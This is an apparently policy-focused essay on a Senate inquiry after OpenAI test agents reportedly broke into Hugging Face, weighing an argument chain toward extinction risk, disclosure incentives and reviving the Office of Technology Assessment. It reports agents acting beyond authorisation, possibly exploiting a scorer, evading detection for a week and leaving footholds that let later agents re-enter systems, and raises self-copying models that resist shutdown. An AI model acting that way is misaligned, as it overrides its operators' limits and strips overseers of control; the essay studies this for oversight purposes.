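Congress had other advantages in the two cases where it acted even though no one had died. After Three Mile Island, it could add new rules to a funding bill for an existing regulator. The Year 2000 problem had a fixed date, and companies wanted the protection from lawsuits that Congress offered. Like Three Mile Island, the Hugging Face incident was alarming but killed no one, but the United States has no AI regulator whose powers Congress could extend.

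### From the Hugging Face incident to extinction

Hawley's letter mentioned the break-in and the risk of extinction together, but the argument from one to the other needs several steps:

1. OpenAI's agents acted outside what the company had authorised.
2. The cause lies in the way developers build and train agents, so it will recur.
3. Later models will be much more capable.
4. Developers' ability to control them will not keep pace.
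5. Agents outside human control could do irreversible harm, including human extinction.

An investigation can settle whether the agents acted without authority, and OpenAI has largely conceded that they did. Their job included breaking into test programs but not attacking another company.

The most useful question for a committee is whether the attack had a general cause. If the agents attacked because the exercises were unsolvable and they made a mistaken assumption about the scorer, OpenAI can design better tests, but if training rewards agents for succeeding by any means, better tests will only hide the problem. Several OpenAI models have now entered systems without permission in different settings, which suggests a general cause. A committee could examine the training records, count earlier incidents and ask Anthropic and Google for the same figures.

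Investigators could judge how far to trust AI companies' current forecasts of capability growth by comparing the companies' past internal forecasts with what their models later did. They could not verify Marius Hobbhahn's prediction, which Liu reported, that AI research would be fully automated within two years.

They could measure control in a similar way, by tracking how long companies took to notice each escape and whether the delay was getting shorter. OpenAI missed the Hugging Face attack for a week, but it later warned New South Wales of a break-in within 48 hours. RedState, a conservative news site, also saw a sign of restraint in OpenAI's decision in September to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed its safety standards. That decision counts in the company's favour, but most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release,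 so keeping a dangerous model off the market does not make it safe to test.

No investigation could test whether the harm would be irreversible. OpenAI stopped its agents in July by shutting down the tests, but this did not undo everything they had done, and material they left behind had already let later agents back into OpenAI's systems. A committee could find out whether a model can copy itself to outside computers and whether anyone could then switch it off. The committee would still have to judge how and why such a model might kill everyone, and the July logs contain almost no evidence about either.

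The probabilities of the steps also multiply. Suppose someone accepts that the agents acted without authority and gives each of the other four claims an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it are true. The whole argument then has a probability of about 41 per cent, or about 6 per cent if each claim gets a 50 per cent chance. Two people who differ moderately about each step can therefore disagree sharply about extinction, and better evidence on a single step could bring them closer. The argument leaves out deliberate misuse of AI by people, so rejecting one step does not make the risk zero.

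### Objections to the investigation

Mother Jones, which dismissed the Senate inquiry as a mild concession, noted that most AI bills had not even reached a committee vote. Hearings can substitute for laws. In Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Client Risks Rise With Increased Congressional Probes*, Emily Loeb, a lawyer who represents companies in congressional investigations, said that members hold hearings partly because they have fewer chances to legislate. Waxman's hearings were also theatrical, but they worked because he had documents to release. Hawley has not published any from OpenAI, so Mother Jones has the stronger argument for now, though a subpoena from his successor could change that.

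JB Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, welcomed the inquiry but told Common Dreams that "an investigation is only a start" and that Congress should decide what binding safeguards it needs. Light's results support him, since 60 of the 100 investigations had limited impact or none. Congress can act before Hawley's questions are answered. It already knows enough to require incident reports, though it might reasonably want more evidence before adopting Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban a kind of AI.

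Some critics distrust the people warning about AI risk. RedState reported that a communications firm with ties to the AI safety movement had worked with Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, although he had told Fox News that no third parties had helped him. If the report is accurate, he misled the public about his campaign, and senators should ask him about it. RedState conceded that this did not prove his predictions wrong.

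Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suspected a commercial motive behind Anthropic's warnings. According to The Blaze's *Bessent blames Sam Altman for OpenAI's rogue tech* (2026), he said that the company was warning of a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world while asking the government for protection from liability, which he called "good business for them, bad business for the American people." A company could well exploit a frightening forecast, but Congress does not have to grant liability protection in response. Hawley heard the same warnings and proposed making developers pay for the damage they cause.

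The objection that safety rules help China is much stronger against a pause than against an investigation. RedState is right that the United States cannot set China's rules. But answering questions and handing over records need not stop a company from training its next model. An investigation might even help the United States compete. Foreign hackers might be able to exploit the same weaknesses in OpenAI's systems that its agents did, so getting them fixed could make American models harder to steal.

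The objection I would expect companies to press hardest, that disclosure discourages candour, has real force.

Within seven weeks of publishing its timeline, OpenAI had received Hawley's letter, a lawsuit and subpoenas from California and the Federal Trade Commission. Other developers may conclude that they should write down and publish less.

Legislators have previously protected reports without excusing the conduct they describe, as in the Year 2000 disclosure act. American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA since 1976. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty if they do so within ten days and the mistake was not deliberate, criminal or part of an accident. A similar rule for AI companies would work best alongside compulsory reporting, so that a company could not gain by staying silent.

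### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own agency for judging new technologies. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, partly because members were tired of depending on the executive branch for technical advice. The office began work in 1974. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it.

When a committee asked for a study, the staff of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), who numbered up to about 200, assembled a panel of experts and interested parties, drafted a report, sent it to outside reviewers and set out options for Congress without recommending one. OTA produced about 750 reports this way. In 1993, it estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax spores, spread over Washington on a calm, clear night, could kill between one and three million people. It could make this estimate without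 saying how likely such an attack was. A committee could ask for the same kind of estimate about AI, such as what a model able to copy itself could do before anyone stopped it.

Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and wanted to show that they would cut Congress's own spending. Critics said OTA was slow and duplicated other agencies' work, and some conservatives still resented its sceptical studies of President Reagan's missile defence plans. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, tried to save the office, but Congress ended its funding and it closed in September 1995.

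Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) were right that it was slow. Many of its reports took more than a year, and a report on a particular AI model would be out of date by then. But closing it saved only about $20 million a year, roughly 1 per cent of the legislative budget, and Congress lost people who could tell a committee what to ask for. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it. It would probably also need to amend the law, which forbids OTA to run its own laboratories or test facilities.

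GAO has taken over some of OTA's work. It began assessing technologies in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. Its 2026 tests of four chatbots were more practical than most of what OTA did, but they covered only publicly available products. METR and Apollo Research know more about testing advanced agents, but AI companies decide what they may see. A revived OTA would also depend on the companies for access unless Congress gave it a legal right to test unreleased models.
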